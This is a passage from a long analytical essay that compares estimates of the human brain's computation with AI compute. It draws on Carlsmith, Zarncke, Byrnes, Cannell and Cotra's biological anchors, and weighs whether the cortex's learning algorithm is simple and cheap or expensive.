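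The choice of classifier makes an even bigger difference. If the standard is human performance, the right choice is the classifier that reaches it with the least compute, and networks had passed the human score on ImageNet by 2015. Zarncke instead chose CoAtNet-7, one of the most accurate classifiers, which used far more compute. Carlsmith looks at classifiers that are roughly as accurate as people. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. That is 2,600 times less than CoAtNet-7 needs, and using it reduces the estimate for the cortex to 5.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

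The estimate also falls as programmers improve their methods, even though the brain stays the same. According to the earlier finding, the training compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy halves about every nine months, which is a hundredfold drop in five years. The uncertainty range for that drop runs from about fivefold to 30,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown had previously found a 44-fold reduction for AlexNet's level of accuracy, with a halving time of 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu show that such results can vary about tenfold depending on whether the accuracy target is easy or difficult.

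These figures apply to training, but engineers can also make a finished classifier run with less compute. One of Shor's commenters mentions storing the weights with less precision and skipping connections with weights near zero, and claims that such methods cut the compute by at least a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy.

A classifier can therefore show at most that a certain amount of compute is enough for its task, not that the task requires that much. Scaled up by neuron count, that amount is enough for the whole brain only if the rest of the brain needs no more compute per neuron than the part that does this task.

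### From the visual cortex to the rest

Cortical uniformity would imply equal computing requirements across areas if it meant that every area performs the same computation, but the evidence for that is weak. A shared learning rule isn't enough, because two parts of an artificial network can both learn by backpropagation and still need very different amounts of computation per unit.

V1 is also an unusual area to scale up from, because it has about 2.5 times the usual number of neurons under each patch of surface. If computation depends on surface area instead of the number of neurons, the cortex is equivalent to about 141 V1s instead of 57, and the estimate rises to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The estimate also depends on how many connections each neuron has. Prefrontal neurons have up to 23 times as many spines as V1 neurons. If every neuron in the cortex needed 23 times as much computation as one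 in V1, the estimate would be 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is surely too high.

The table changes one of Zarncke's inputs at a time and applies the result to the cortex alone.

| Choice | Calculation | FLOP/s for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Zarncke's inputs | 2.6 × 10¹³ × 57 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| EfficientNet-B2 instead of CoAtNet-7 | 10¹⁰ × 57 | 5.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Scaling by surface area | 2.6 × 10¹³ × 141 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
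| Labelling is 10% of V1's work | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 0.1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Labelling is 0.3% of V1's work | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 0.003 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

The highest result is almost a million times the lowest, and none of the choices is absurd.

### Why several estimates come out near a petaflop

Despite this spread, several well-known estimates are close to one petaflop/s, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that a machine this fast may match the brain's basic capacity. He compared AI systems for narrow tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work, so his argument relies on the same kind of premises as Zarncke's. Carlsmith notes that Drexler also assumed that a given volume of brain has less neural activity than the same volume of active retina. If so, scaling up from the retina by volume would overestimate the brain's computation.

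Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. One scales up from the retina or the visual cortex. Another uses physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so the brain's energy supply limits how much it can compute. A third uses the rate at which the brain's parts communicate, though Carlsmith discusses this only briefly.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the remaining method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The range also covers simple models of when neurons fire and how connections change with learning. His median for one specific type of brain model is around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match human performance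 with the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The estimates are not fully independent, since Drexler's work inspired part of the argument behind Carlsmith's section on the visual cortex. Zarncke's inputs give 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the cortex only because he happened to choose V1 and CoAtNet-7. Carlsmith's count of signals is better evidence because it doesn't depend on classifiers, but its estimate of 10¹⁵ is the middle of a range that spans a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex comparisons only as weak evidence that this range isn't much too low.

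Counting parts can also give a far too high estimate. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100 processor. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 20 billion transistors and a billion ticks a second, that gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the processor can do. An estimate based on signals between neurons could be too high for the same reason if the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent a single quantity.

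The estimate could also be too low. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to accurately predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might predict the output as well. Predicting a neuron's output precisely may also take far more computation than the neuron contributes to thought.

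### The cost of learning

All these figures are for inference compute, or for a brain running at its ordinary pace. They don't include the compute needed to train an artificial network of the same size. ResNet-152, another image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label an image, and Carlsmith reports that its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as labeling a billion images. AlexNet's training took as much as labeling about 350 million images. Zarncke's numbers for CoAtNet-7, 2 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 2.6 × 10¹² per image, imply 77 billion. At ten images a second, CoAtNet-7 would have to run nonstop for about 240 years to match its training compute. Since the ratio of training compute to compute per image differs about 200-fold between these three classifiers, we can't work out a brain-sized system's training compute from its inference compute.

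Zarncke therefore scaled up the training compute separately. He multiplied CoAtNet-7's 2 × 10²³ FLOP by 307 and spread the total over 18 years of growing up. He reports 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but his inputs yield about 1.1 × 10¹⁷, roughly twice as much. For the cortex alone, they yield 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the brain uses as much computation per neuron to learn its skills as a classifier uses to learn labels from a large collection of pictures. A better learning rule could reduce that amount, while skills that take more practice than labelling could raise it.

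Animals may learn quite differently from classifiers. Shor found that bees needed orders of magnitude fewer examples of such tasks than the models did, although evolution may have given the bees useful knowledge in advance. The low compute figure for the model in the maze comparison covers only labelling a picture, not training. Shor thinks a bee's learning during its life may be less like training than like a trained language model learning from the text in its prompt. Erdil and Besiroglu saw no clear improvement over time in how well image classifiers used their data, so better methods have done little to reduce the number of examples classifiers need relative to bees.

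## The argument that the missing ingredient is simple and cheap

A human brain learns to see, speak and do mathematics on about 20 watts of power, and it needs far less data than AI systems do. Some people infer from this that whatever AI lacks must be short to write down and cheap to run. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The cortex runs a single learning algorithm.
2. That algorithm produces abstract thought as well as vision.
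3. Genes specify it, so its description is short.
4. The brain runs it on modest power.
5. Therefore, a short program on modest hardware could do what a brain does.

Jeff Hawkins and Andrew Ng argue mainly for the idea of one general algorithm, as does *How uniform is the neocortex?* by Zhu. Steven Byrnes, who defended cortical uniformity against Marcus in 2020, argues both for that idea and for the conclusion that the missing ingredient is simple and cheap.

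### One algorithm for sight and thought

Hawkins reasons that if every area of the cortex runs the same algorithm, the algorithm can't be specific to any one sense and has to handle both the edge of a table and a line of reasoning. *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes his explanation that one algorithm can do this because the world is nested. Notes form intervals, intervals form phrases, and phrases form songs. A house has rooms, a room has windows, and a window has latches made of smaller parts. An algorithm that notices which parts regularly occur together, and then treats each combination as a part at the next level, would work on all of these.

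This description fits the visual system well, which has edge detectors at the lowest levels and, much higher up, neurons that respond to pictures of one particular person. It fits planning and mathematics less well. A proof consists of steps and smaller steps, but finding a new proof means combining steps that have never occurred together.

Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, popularised the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis in his lectures, citing the ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual signals. He concluded that researchers might not need a separate program for each ability if they could find something close to the brain's algorithm and let it learn them all. But the ferret experiments involved only primary sensory areas, so his conclusion goes well beyond what they showed.

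Zhu once thought that recognising images, forming sentences and judging a position in the board game Go might depend on separate and very complicated mechanisms. Then a single method, gradient descent on large amounts of data, produced good results in image recognition, speech synthesis and Go. Zhu infers that general learning algorithms exist, which makes it more likely that the cortex has one, but doesn't claim that the cortex works like an artificial neural network.

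Go is the most surprising of these cases, because judging a position requires a sense of strategy and a small change on the board can reverse the judgement. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero normally looks ahead through possible moves, but its network can also choose a move from the current position alone. Without lookahead, it had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055. The earlier version that beat the European champion 5–0 was rated 3,144, so the network alone would be expected to win about 37% of its games against that version. With lookahead, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose to 5,185. Pattern recognition is enough for very good play, but the best play also requires lookahead, which adds to inference compute.

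Zhu also points out that most of deep learning's tools date from the 1990s, and that the boom came from using them with unprecedented amounts of computation. The same successes are therefore evidence that a general method can be simple and still require a lot of computation.

### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never become general intelligences. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks this requires a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

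His main evidence is the cortex, which he considers more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what those layers do, and have built only toy simulations from them. He argues that a complete theory would let programmers build a system with all the abilities of the cortex, including inventing new sciences. Since nobody can do that yet, he concludes that there must be an important learning algorithm left to discover.

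Byrnes also offers an argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change that design after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with the same brain design went on to develop farming, computers and rockets. None of these had much to do with survival on the African savannah, so the brain can't have evolved a special part for rocketry.

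That is a good argument for a general ability to learn, but the comparison with chimpanzees limits only what evolution added recently. One commenter on the post suggests that rats may already have all the fundamental insights. Much of what evolved later would then have served to support a bigger brain, for example by growing extra blood vessels and preventing brain cancer. The difference between a rat and a person would be largely one of scale, which takes little genetic information to describe but a lot of computation to run.

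### What the genome limits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries at most 2 bits of information:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits = 775 megabytes.

A full wiring diagram of the brain would be far longer than the genome. Specifying which of 86 billion neurons a connection leads to takes a little over 36 bits. For 10¹⁴ connections, that comes to about 450 terabytes, almost 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and puts it at a factor of at least a million. The genes therefore can't list all the connections. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) concludes that they specify a developmental process that builds a brain that can learn.

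A few rules can generate many connections. Growing nerve fibres find their targets partly through molecules on the surface of other cells. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes algorithms inspired by this, in which a small network generates the weights of a larger one. Suppose 1,000 artificial neurons all connect to one another, which takes about a million weights, and each neuron has a short label. A small network with, say, 2,000 weights could calculate the strength of any connection from the two neurons' labels. Describing all the connections would then take 2,000 weights and 1,000 labels instead of a million weights.

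*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks built in a similar way had much more compressible weights than directly trained ones and performed as well on two toy tasks. One task was parity, or deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. This shows that a short description can be enough to produce a working network, but the tasks were much simpler than language or planning.

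The genome limits only description length, and that limit is loose. Its 775 megabytes could hold about 130 million words of plain text, or more than a thousand long novels. That is enough to describe the 20 algorithms Marblestone considered possible, or even 2,000. The real limit is lower because the genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and much of its sequence has no known function.

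However, some of the description may lie outside the genome. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) compares the genome to a compressed code that development decodes with help from the environment. A genome needs a living cell, just as a program needs a computer. The cell probably adds little that is specific to intelligence, because liver cells use much the same machinery.

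The limit also does not apply to what a person learns. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, the amount a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. He later raised this upper bound to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The two bounds are 13 and 130 times the size of the genome. If an adult's knowledge is close to either bound, most of it must have come from experience.

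A good learner can still add a lot to what it is given. Byrnes notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. But science took many generations of people learning from one another, so even an AI with the right algorithm would need something to learn from.

The small size of the genome also puts no limit on training compute, because a short program can take a very long time to run. For example, a chess program that tries every continuation fits on a few pages but could never finish computing its first move.

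### Whether AI already has the cortical algorithm

If the cortex does run one short algorithm, AI researchers may already have found it, or something close to it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who has modelled the basal ganglia thinks the cortex builds a large predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does. (The transformer is the network design behind most language models.) On this view, language models lack any equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex, and general intelligence would come from adding parts to a language model without replacing its learning algorithm.

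Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know about the other components, such as learning from reward, and use them where they help. This answer is weaker than it seems, because researchers can know that the brain learns from reward without knowing which rewards evolution built in. Some learning also depends on areas outside the cortex. Fear conditioning, in which an animal learns to fear a signal that comes before something unpleasant, relies on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. A copy of the cortical algorithm would include neither the built-in rewards nor the learning that happens outside the cortex.

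Another commenter cites Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning and believes that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several rivals to the transformer, including RWKV and Mamba, do only about as well, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Gradient descent on a lot of data is also a very simple idea, and people who are still waiting for a simple core may have failed to recognise it as one.

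However, the rival designs also learn by gradient descent, mostly from the same kinds of text. Another commenter points out that if they all reach a similar level, the cause could be something they share. Their similar performance is therefore poor evidence about a very different learning algorithm.

Comparisons between language models and the brain provide more direct evidence. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cites studies in which activity inside language models resembled activity in the brain's language areas, and concludes that both perform mostly the same computations. Another reader thought at least one of these studies supported a much weaker conclusion, that particular parts of both systems respond to the same word.

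Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture. In it, the visual cortex is a convolutional network, but scientists know only about networks with a separate weight for every connection. They would find similar features in similar layers of the brain and their networks, and conclude that the brain uses the kind of network they know. Their mistake would show up mainly in how many examples each system needed and how it handled unusual input. The number of examples needed is also one of the clearest differences between people and language models, so matching activity in the two doesn't settle whether they learn in the same way.

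Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, rejects the comparison between brains and artificial networks at a more basic level. Artificial neural networks descend from the model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, and Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes Cobb as saying of that model, "Nervous systems aren't wired up like that at all." This is a good reason not to treat a neural network as a wiring diagram of the brain, but it is a weaker objection to Millidge, because two very different circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

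If Millidge is right, the cortical algorithm may be simple, but that would be no reason to expect AI to need little compute. Training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, with machine learning's version of the algorithm took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the estimate Byrnes uses. Anything still missing would have to come from elsewhere, and the uniformity of the cortex would not be evidence of how much compute that missing part needs.

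### Why nobody has found it

An algorithm that made human-level AI cheap would be worth a fortune, so the fact that nobody seems to have found one is some evidence against it. Byrnes concedes that valuable ideas seldom go unused for long, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and its proof could still turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. These cases show that a simple idea can be hard to find, but they don't show that an algorithm for cheap human-level AI exists.

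Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks it will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people in nearly every field. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, implies millions of person-years for the same progress. His estimate excludes the work needed for the first impressive result, which he expects to be most of the total.

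Several commenters doubt that even the last stretch would be so short. One argues that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to develop. Another points out that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several innovations that were each useful alone. If there are 20 of these, researchers might build a weak or very expensive general intelligence with the first few and then need years to find the rest.

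One reply is to compare the brain to a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So gradual evolution doesn't guarantee gradual progress for engineers who copy the brain, although it might for engineers who don't.

### From simple to cheap

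Nothing in the argument so far limits the amount of computation. The brain's low power consumption doesn't either, because neurons may do far more computation per unit of energy than a computer chip. Energy would also add little to the cost. Byrnes calculates, in a reply to a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that a machine using a thousand times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

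His argument about running an AI also needs a premise he calls the brain bound, that a human-level AI needs no more computation than a brain does. He estimates the brain's computation using Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons, choosing values near the low end. With 10¹⁴ connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and 1 FLOP per signal, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

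Byrnes would also divide by something like 100, because imitating the neurons that run an algorithm takes more work than running the algorithm directly. He doesn't justify the exact factor, but he illustrates the effect well with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A nearly perfect imitation of it struggled on a 3,000-megahertz computer, while looser versions that still played the games ran on 25-megahertz machines. The nearly perfect imitation therefore needed a processor about 120 times as fast.

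Byrnes therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023, he thought it 75% likely that a single computer with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, a few years after the method became widely known. For an AI that he considered less demanding, the median estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times his limit.

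This estimate may be too low because of how the brain stores and connects information. Graphics processors are fast when every number in a large block is used, but most pairs of neurons in the brain have no connection. One commenter calculated that storing the missing connections as zeros would raise the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Fetching the weights from memory would also limit the speed, so a model with 10¹⁴ connections would need about 100 of these cards.

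Byrnes doesn't think an AI has to store 10¹⁴ connections, because he believes a brain's useful knowledge would fit in far less space. The card can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, but his corrected limit of 100 gigabytes would exceed its 24 gigabytes of memory. He kept his probabilities anyway, partly because he expects researchers to find ways around a memory problem.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming card would be enough to train such an AI from scratch, not just to run it, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 more than seven years at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes suggests that one card might take "many months", which implies perhaps a tenth of that compute or less. In practice, he expects researchers to use something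 like ten data-centre processors for a couple of weeks.

These guesses depend on a second premise, that an AI could learn from about as much experience as a person gets while growing up. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites Karnofsky's claim that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. The table shows how much depends on this ratio, using 300 million as the higher value.

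| Computation while running | Training at a ratio of 20 | Training at a ratio of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes's upper limit) | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (middle of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (top of that range) | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP |

The compute needed to train the missing ingredient depends much more on how quickly it learns than on how much computation the brain does each second. Even the highest estimate of the brain's computation gives only about three times GPT-4's training compute if the ratio is 20. If the ratio is 300 million, even Byrnes's low estimate gives 50,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

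Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference between the two ratios. One possibility he mentions is that a system as large as the brain would keep benefiting from training for millions of years, but people don't live that long. He thinks there is probably some truth in this but is somewhat sceptical that it explains most of the difference. One reason he gives is that the cortex probably learns too differently from a transformer to have the same relation between size and ideal training time.

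A child may also learn quickly because evolution has supplied a head start. Byrnes thinks this head start consists mostly of settings and a rough network layout that a small team could find by trial and error. The genome limits it to 775 megabytes, but a small amount of the right information can save a huge amount of learning.

The first version of a simple algorithm might also be very inefficient. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate much of AI research. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes himself considers the most likely way for his hardware estimate to be badly wrong is that researchers miss a principle that makes the brain vastly more efficient, and reach human-level AI without it by using far more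 compute.

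## The argument that the missing ingredient is expensive

Others also start from the premise that the cortex is uniform, but conclude that general intelligence takes an enormous amount of computation. Some point to the size of the human cortex, some to the complexity of a single neuron, and some to how much a simple learning rule has to learn.

### More of the same cortex

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts two views of the mind. On the "evolved modularity" view, popular in evolutionary psychology, the brain is a collection of inborn programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. On Cannell's view, the genome supplies a learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns nearly everything else. He traces this view back to Mountcastle's idea that the cortex is uniform.

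The genome can't list every connection in a big brain, so it specifies patterns and repeats them. This implies that the brain's design is short even though the brain is large. Cannell sees no reason to think that V1, with its hundreds of millions of neurons, has a more complicated inborn design than a smaller area. Repeating a pattern a billion times adds almost nothing to the length of the description, but a computer has to run every copy.

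If brains differ mainly in how many copies they have and how long those copies learn, general intelligence should arrive when engineers can match both. In 2015, Cannell estimated that one graphics processor could train a network of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. He put the brain at 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, so matching it would have taken 10,000 processors by either measure. In a later online exchange, he wrote that there is "no hard secret to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and that researchers had known most of the necessary designs for decades.

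The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel provides the best biological support for this view. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains get larger, so a bigger brain gains relatively few of them. In primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to the brain's weight. In 2009, she calculated that a rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, and a primate brain of the same weight about 93 billion. The human brain weighs about that much and has 86 billion, so it looks like an enlarged primate brain. Even the lower average of 67 billion from a second research group is much closer to the primate figure than to the rodent one. But counting neurons can't show whether the way they connect or learn also changed.

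Like Byrnes, Cannell argues from the short time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, about six or seven million years ago. He thinks this was long enough for evolution to adjust settings, such as brain size and the length of childhood, but too short for a major new design. The short time limits how much new genetic information evolution could have added, but a small addition can still have a large effect, just as a one-line change can transform a program.

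The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that the last step, from chimpanzee to human intelligence, took fairly little extra computation. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If people also take twice as long to grow up, which is a generous assumption, a human childhood involves about six times as much computation. Training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. So if people differ from chimpanzees only in the amount of computation, nearly all the scaling up needed to reach human intelligence is needed to match the chimpanzee.

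Other large brains provide a test of Cannell's view. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, which fits. The long-finned pilot whale fits less well, because its cortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Cannell replies that the whale matures earlier and that the open ocean offers less to learn and few chances to use tools. This may be right, but then the number of neurons alone doesn't explain human intelligence, and hands and surroundings matter too.

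Hanson gave the main rival explanation, that language let humans build up culture, and Cannell accepts much of it. He thinks a human raised by animals would only be a smart animal. Brain size also can't explain why people with modern-sized brains lived for many thousands of years before anyone farmed or built a city. If culture is the missing ingredient, earlier generations have already done much of the work of producing it. An AI can read about chemistry without repeating every failed experiment, although it still needs compute to learn from the text.

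Some evidence also suggests that quality matters as well as quantity. In 2013, Han and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitor cells, which develop into support cells for neurons, into newborn mice. The mice later learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice. Cannell said he would not have predicted this, but noted that the human cells seemed to use more energy, which may be worthwhile in a large brain but not in a mouse's.

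### Compute multiplied by time

In 2022, Cannell turned his view into a simple model, in which the capability of a good learning system depends on

computation per second × seconds spent learning.

For a person, he multiplied 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) to get 10²⁵ FLOP. He then made the same estimate for other animals and compared the results with the training compute of AI systems.

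| Brain or AI system | Computation while learning (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (labels photographs) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (writes text) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

The order of the animals is plausible, and so is the order of the AI systems. Comparing the two groups is much harder, because neither hunting nor Go can be used to test both a cat and AlphaGo. Cannell placed the groups side by side largely by his own judgement.

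Compute also has to go into learning something useful. Cannell's extreme example was the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed the equivalent of 5,000 human lifetimes of computation and learned nothing. GPT-4 is a more serious test, because its training compute of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was twice his figure for a person. He considered it at least as capable as the brain's language areas, but said it still lacked a few main components that brains use for planning. He expected researchers to add these soon. Still, if GPT-4 lacked these components despite having more training compute than a person, scale was not the only thing missing.

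### The comparison with flight

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that people can use brute force in place of much of what evolution did. Kokotajlo considers the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency almost no evidence that equally capable AI must be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work nearly as well. A bird's wing flaps, folds and changes shape, for example, but an aeroplane flies with rigid wings and an engine that burns a great deal of fuel. The brain would look just as complicated even if a simple network ten times its size were enough for human-level AI.

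Moravec had made a similar comparison in the 1970s when he wrote that anything will fly with enough power. The history of flight supports this only in part. In December 1903, Samuel Langley's aircraft crashed on take-off with an engine of about 52 horsepower. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew with an engine of about 12. They had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and worked out how to control an aircraft in flight. Powered flight required a light engine, but once such engines existed, success depended on knowing how to design and control the aircraft.

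So the analogy is a good reason not to be discouraged by the brain's complexity, but it doesn't show how much computation would make up for our ignorance, or whether any amount would.

### Neurons that do more than artificial ones

Imitating a large cortex would take even more computation if each neuron does something that an artificial unit doesn't. In a uniform cortex, every area would need the extra computation. If imitating each neuron takes a thousand times as much arithmetic as expected, so does imitating the whole cortex.

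Some extra abilities would require little computation. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues found that certain branches of human cortical neurons respond most strongly to a moderate input and less strongly to a larger one. A branch like this can compute XOR by itself. Computing XOR with artificial threshold units takes two of them, so matching the branch only doubles the number of units.

The network that Beniaguev and his colleagues needed to imitate one neuron requires far more computation. They used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex, including its branches and the channels in its membrane. They sent random signals into its connections and recorded when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the firing, to the millisecond, from the signals alone. In the published version of their study (2021), they report that this took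 a network of five to eight layers.

Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that make a branch respond disproportionately when several signals arrive close together. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. At about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, the cortex's 16 billion neurons would need 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 300,000 times the middle of Carlsmith's range.

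However, imitating a neuron exactly may take far more computation than performing its function. Many connections in the cortex randomly fail to pass on signals, so the brain can't depend on every neuron firing at the right millisecond.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that a well-designed mind could use fewer operations than the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can complete only about 100 sequential steps in the time it takes to recognise something. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A processor can perform a billion steps one after another, and working in sequence often takes far fewer operations in total. Binary search, for example, finds a name in a sorted list with few checks because each check determines where to look next. A system that had to find the name in a single step would need to check the whole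 list at once.

Yudkowsky thinks that slower changes inside neurons, such as those that strengthen a connection for a long time, could need more computation than people expected. If so, an estimate based on counting signals between neurons would be too low. He still finds it absurd that intelligence would depend on every molecule of the neurotransmitters that carry those signals.

Cortical uniformity is a problem for the idea that the missing ingredient is neurons that take a lot of computation to imitate. If every area uses such neurons, V1 does too, and imitating its 280 million at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each would take almost 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. EfficientNet-B2 labels ten pictures a second with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Even if labelling is only 0.3% of V1's work, that share would take more than a million times as much computation as the classifier uses. So most of the computation in the imitation is unnecessary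 for labelling pictures. It could still be necessary for planning or for learning from few examples, but nothing in the study suggests that it is.

### A simple rule with a great deal to learn

If the cortex starts out as a uniform learner, most of what an adult knows has to come from experience. A commenter on Cannell's 2015 essay pointed out that the networks of the time needed a data set the size of ImageNet to recognise pictures well, a million pairs of sentences to translate badly, and days of continuous play to do well at simple video games. People need far less, which suggested to the commenter that they have more built in. Cannell replied that animals with small brains and short lives rely more on inborn circuits because they have less to gain from learning.

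In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much compute is needed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists her median estimate for each anchor and the weight she gave it.

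| Anchor | What has to be matched | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
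| Genome | A brain-sized computation with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra's figures are much higher. Epoch AI reports that her inputs suggested about 10²⁷ FLOP, and that she settled on a median of 10²⁸. She raised it partly because artifacts are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also imply that the AI projects with the largest budgets of the time had a good chance of producing transformative AI, and none had produced it.

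Most of the weight is on the three anchors that assume a brain-sized network trained by gradient descent. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of the brain, in case artificial networks make worse use of their size. The cost is roughly
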